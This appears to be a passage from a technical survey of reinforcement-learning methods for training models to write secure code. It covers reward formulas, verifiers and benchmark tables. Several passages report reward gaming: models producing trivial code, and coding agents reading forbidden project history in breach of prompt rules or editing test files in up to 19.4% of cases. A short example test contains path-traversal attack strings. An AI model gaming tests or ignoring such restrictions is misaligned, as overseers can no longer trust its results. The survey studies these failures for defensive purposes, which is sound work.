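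The effect of the 0.8 reward for refusing changes as the model improves. Suppose a group of eight has three secure programs, three refusals and two vulnerable programs. The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.399, so the secure programs get an advantage of +0.81, the refusals +0.31 and the vulnerable programs −1.69, and training still encourages refusing. Once the vulnerable programs disappear and the group is split evenly between secure programs and refusals, the advantages are +1.00 and −1.00. GRPO then discourages refusing as strongly as it would discourage a complete failure, although the reward for refusing is only 0.2 lower than the reward for secure code.

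The revised reward still accepts a function that contains code but does nothing. Only the separate coding tasks discourage such an answer, and only indirectly. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving generated code and found that optimising a single automated quality signal encourages models to game it, for example by learning to produce trivial code.

Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model to imitate reasoning about the relevant security rules. Their preliminary attempt to skip this stage failed because the base model couldn't produce such reasoning by itself. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

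| Benchmark | What judges the code | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure coding | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python | Functional and security tests | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+ | Functional tests | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+ | Functional tests | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

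The largest gains are on the two benchmarks that use analysers, and one of those uses the same analyser as the reward. On CWEval, where a program must work as well as be secure, the gain is 4 points, all from the imitation stage. The CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 tasks, so the model solved one more task than before. Ordinary coding ability barely changed, rising 2.5 points on HumanEval+ and falling 2.1 on MBPP+.

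When prompts have no tests, a model's security score can rise while the model becomes less useful. The same experiment included SafeCoder, the supervised method that had lowered a CodeLlama model's CWEval scores. SafeCoder raised the 14-billion-parameter model's CodeLMSec score from 39.6% to 97.9%, almost as high as PurpCode's. But the model's CWEval score fell from 48.0% to 20.0%, and the share of harmless security-related requests it answered fell from 90.1% to 26.3%.

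### SecCoderX and SRCode: models as verifiers

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* presents SecCoderX, which has 24,000 prompts covering 24 CWE types and five programming languages. The paper gives three reasons for not using a static analyser. Analysers support a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, the better ones are too slow for thousands of rollouts per step, and many need code that compiles, but a model often writes only a single function. PurpCode's batching weakens the speed objection, at least for Python, but the other two still apply.

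The replacement is an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on real vulnerabilities to reason about a program before judging whether it is vulnerable. It also receives the CWE type that the prompt was meant to provoke, so it only has to look for one kind of mistake. Averaged over four benchmarks, its precision is 59.4% and its recall 81.2%, compared with 59.2% and 75.9% for GPT-4.1. At that precision, about two in five of the programs it flags are secure. If half of the benchmark programs are vulnerable, it flags more than half of the secure ones.

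SecCoderX's substitute for tests, the comparison with the model's earlier answer, has two parts. The length score is 1 if the number of lines has changed by between −30% and +50%, −0.5 if the program has shrunk by 30% to 50%, and −2 otherwise. A similarity score between 0 and 1 compares the two programs' syntax trees and ignores the names of variables. The total reward is

```
r = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)
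```

where format is 1 for a correctly formatted answer and security is 2 if the verifier finds no weakness and 0 otherwise. Some possible totals for correctly formatted answers are:

| Rollout | Length score | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged secure, usual length, similar structure | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Judged secure, usual length, very different structure | 1 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| Judged vulnerable, usual length | 1 | any | 2.0 |
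| Judged secure, 80% shorter | −2 | 0.1 | −3.4 |

The formula correctly scores nearly empty answers below vulnerable ones. It is less effective at penalizing a program of the usual length that no longer works, which could score 6.2, three times as much as a working program with a vulnerability.

In practice, the trained models lost little functionality. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model's CWEval functionality score fell from 60.2% to 56.1%, while its safety rate rose from 33.6% to 38.7%. A combined measure, which gives each secure program credit for the share of functional tests it passes, rose from 32.9% to 34.3%. On CyberSecEval, the combined measure rose from 32.0% to 37.3%, but that benchmark has no functional tests, so the team used a language model to grade functionality. The smaller Qwen model gained 3.9 points on CWEval's combined measure, and CodeLlama lost 0.9. Removing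 the syntax-tree term lowered functionality by 5.6 points and made the code slightly more secure, so the term partly preserves behaviour.

SRCode rewards parts of a program separately, since a weakness may depend on one line. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) use a teacher model to mark the tokens that implement a protection, and each marked token earns a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a weakness, it spreads a penalty over the whole program. Their dataset, PrimeVul+, has 2,500 tasks covering 14 CWE types, but reinforcement learning uses only the part that asks for new code.

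This method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model's share of correct and secure answers on CWEval from 28.9% to 38.5% in C and C++, and from 45.0% to 54.2% in Python. Ordinary PPO reached 26.9% in C and C++ and 45.8% in Python. The method's CWEval gains are larger than PurpCode's or SecCoderX's, though the base models and training data also differ. The reward depends entirely on the teacher's reading of the code. Since each marked token adds the same bonus, a model might also increase its reward by adding needless checks.

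### Add security tests to repository tasks

Executed tests can check function and security in the same program, but few projects supply the security tests, so a person or a model has to write them. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) cites a survey of 26,803 catalogued vulnerabilities in which 70.2% of the fixes contained no test files.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *AuraForge*. They built AuraGym, a set of 679 tasks covering 177 CWE types, from 344 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. As in SusVibes, the agent has to rewrite a feature that once had a vulnerability, and the request doesn't mention that vulnerability.

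A model first states what an attacker must never achieve and lists different ways to attempt it. It then writes tests that make those attempts and check their effect. For the earlier `read_report` function, such a test might look like this:

```
ATTACKS = ["../private/salaries",                 # climbs out of the folder
           os.path.abspath("private/salaries")]   # names the file directly

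@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", ATTACKS)
def test_private_file_stays_private(name):
    try:
        result = read_report(name)
    except Exception:
        result = ""                 # refusing the request is fine
    assert SECRET not in str(result)
```

The first attack catches the unsafe rollout described earlier, while the original function passes. The second attack catches a program that rejects ".." but builds the path with `os.path.join`. That program would still open the private file, because `os.path.join` drops the reports folder when the name is a full path.

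AuraForge runs each set of tests on the vulnerable and the fixed version in fresh containers. It accepts the set only if both runs finish without errors in the tests themselves, so a missing library or a failed connection never counts as evidence of a weakness. At least one test must also fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one.

These two runs can't show whether the tests accept other secure designs. A test that required Python's `FileNotFoundError` would satisfy both conditions for `read_report`, but would reject a program that refuses the same request with a `PermissionError`. The test above accepts either error because it checks only whether the secret leaked.

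To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared their tests with the developers' own on 2,450 working solutions from two models:

| | Developers' tests | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Tasks on which the tests rejected every secure solution | 33 of 183 | 4 of 183 |

Most of the developers' false alarms came from tests that required a detail of the historical fix. On the 33 tasks in the last row, secure code would never have received a reward based on those tests. The rejection rates for vulnerable solutions are probably too high for both sets, because the team treated their verdict as correct whenever they agreed, which was on 93% of solutions. A vulnerable solution that both sets missed was therefore counted as secure.

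The team then collected solutions that passed both kinds of test and used supervised training to teach Qwen3.5-4B to imitate them. They leave reinforcement learning with these tests to future work. They evaluated the model on SusVibes and on 82 new JavaScript and TypeScript tasks. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the share of working solutions rose by 19.7 percentage points, and the share that worked and were secure rose by 6.2. Training on tasks with the developers' tests raised these shares by 14.9 and 4.4 points.

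The absolute numbers are small. Over all 268 evaluation tasks, the model wrote about 4 working and secure solutions before training, 14 after training with the developers' tests and 18 after training with AuraForge's. AuraForge's result combines the advantages of better tests and more training tasks, because only about half of AuraGym's tasks have developers' tests. Much of the security gain came from better coding in general. On SusVibes, 16% of the model's working solutions were secure before training, 22% after training with the developers' tests and 21% after training with AuraForge's.

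Repository tasks also give agents ways to cheat. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 attempts at SusVibes in which agents had access to the project's history and the internet, but the prompt forbade looking up the original code. Agents found and used that code in 16% of the attempts, mostly through the history. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that before defences were added, agents read the history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. A sudden rise in reward, with patches that closely match the original code, is therefore a reason to read the rollouts. AuraGym removes the history and installed copies of the feature, blocks network access, and adds the security tests only after the agent has finished.

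### Other security environments of late 2026

Many other security environments now exist, but most reward something other than writing secure code. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes 69,854 environments in which an agent looks for a vulnerability and develops an attack or a repair. In *Antares* (2026), the reward depends on naming the files that contain a known vulnerability, and the training data covers 255 CWE types. Agents in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) have to construct an input that triggers a particular bug.

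For *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used agents to build whole projects with planted vulnerabilities for other agents to find and repair. The 353 tasks cover 151 CWE types, and the best system tested solved 28.33% of the tasks. SecProbe is for evaluation, but its rules for admitting tasks would also suit training data. The reference solution must score exactly 100 on the hidden tests, and every deliberately weakened copy of it must score 80 or less. The second rule exposes tests that miss one of the protections.

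All these tasks make clear to the agent that they are about security, but developers who ask for a new feature usually don't mention it. A model that can find a weakness when asked may still introduce one when the request is about something else. In Sun and colleagues' study, models recognised most of the flaws in their own code only on review, which suggests that a model can be good at finding flaws without being good at avoiding them. Environments such as AuraGym, which combine ordinary requests with hidden security tests, are therefore more relevant to secure coding.

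### Comparing the three verifiers

The choice of tasks partly determines the choice of verifier. An analyser or a model can judge almost any answer, while an executed attack needs a program that runs and a known way to harm it. Le and colleagues tested examples of all three on CWEval:

| | Static analyser (CodeQL) | Model that reads the code (GPT-5.2) | Executed attack (FALCON's fixed rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
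| Coverage | Weaknesses with a matching rule | Potentially any weakness, including missing checks | Weaknesses that a prepared attack reaches |
| Insecure cases detected | 33.6% | 72.0% | 97.4% |
| False alarms on secure cases | 18.0% | 50.4% | 2.3% |
| Main cost | Computing time | A model call for every rollout | Writing attacks and running a sandbox |
| What a pass proves | No rule matched | The model saw no weakness | The prepared attacks did not succeed |

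The results in the last column are better than they would be in everyday use, because Le and colleagues ran the programs on CWEval's own attack inputs. The rules only had to detect whether a known attack had worked, and finding the attack is often harder. Le and colleagues also warn that a model trained for a long time against the same prepared attacks may learn to resist only those.

Judging the result of an attack is easier for a model than judging source code. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 88.0% when it read records of what programs had done and 61.2% when it read the programs themselves. The full FALCON verifier, which calls the model only when its fixed rules are inconclusive, reached 98.6% accuracy at about a fourteenth of the cost of judging the source code, not counting the cost of writing the attacks.

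*MiMo-V2.6* reports rejecting a language model as the judge for its bug-triggering tasks because the model gave different verdicts on the same input. Under GRPO, an inconsistent judge gives identical programs different rewards, and the trainer reinforces the difference.

Executed tests also have defects. According to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), each BaxBench scenario runs only one to four security tests, and the whole benchmark checks 13 types of weakness. Some programs fail BaxBench's functional tests because they enforce a security requirement the tests don't expect. In another benchmark, the programs for two tasks never ran, and a model marked all their security tests as passed after reading the code.

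Combining verifiers can help if they rely on different evidence. In Le and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, adding executed attacks improved both the static-analysis reward and the reward from the trained scoring model. Averaging those two rewards, which are both based on reading the code without running it, did no better than static analysis alone, with 56.9% of the larger model's programs correct and secure.

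The verifier that measures the result has to be different from the one that supplies the reward. Le and colleagues showed why in an experiment without training, in which GPT-5.4 mini revised its CWEval programs over five rounds. When a language model judged the code by reading it, the share of programs judged secure rose by 16.0 percentage points, but the share that passed the benchmark's functional and security tests didn't rise. With FALCON instead, the two shares rose by 33.3 and 25.2 points.

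The comparison should also give the untrained model an equal chance. Kadam compared 66 published techniques with a simple alternative that uses the same computing budget to generate several programs, ranks them partly by an analyser's results, and keeps the top one. Only one technique beat this alternative on its main target by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce.
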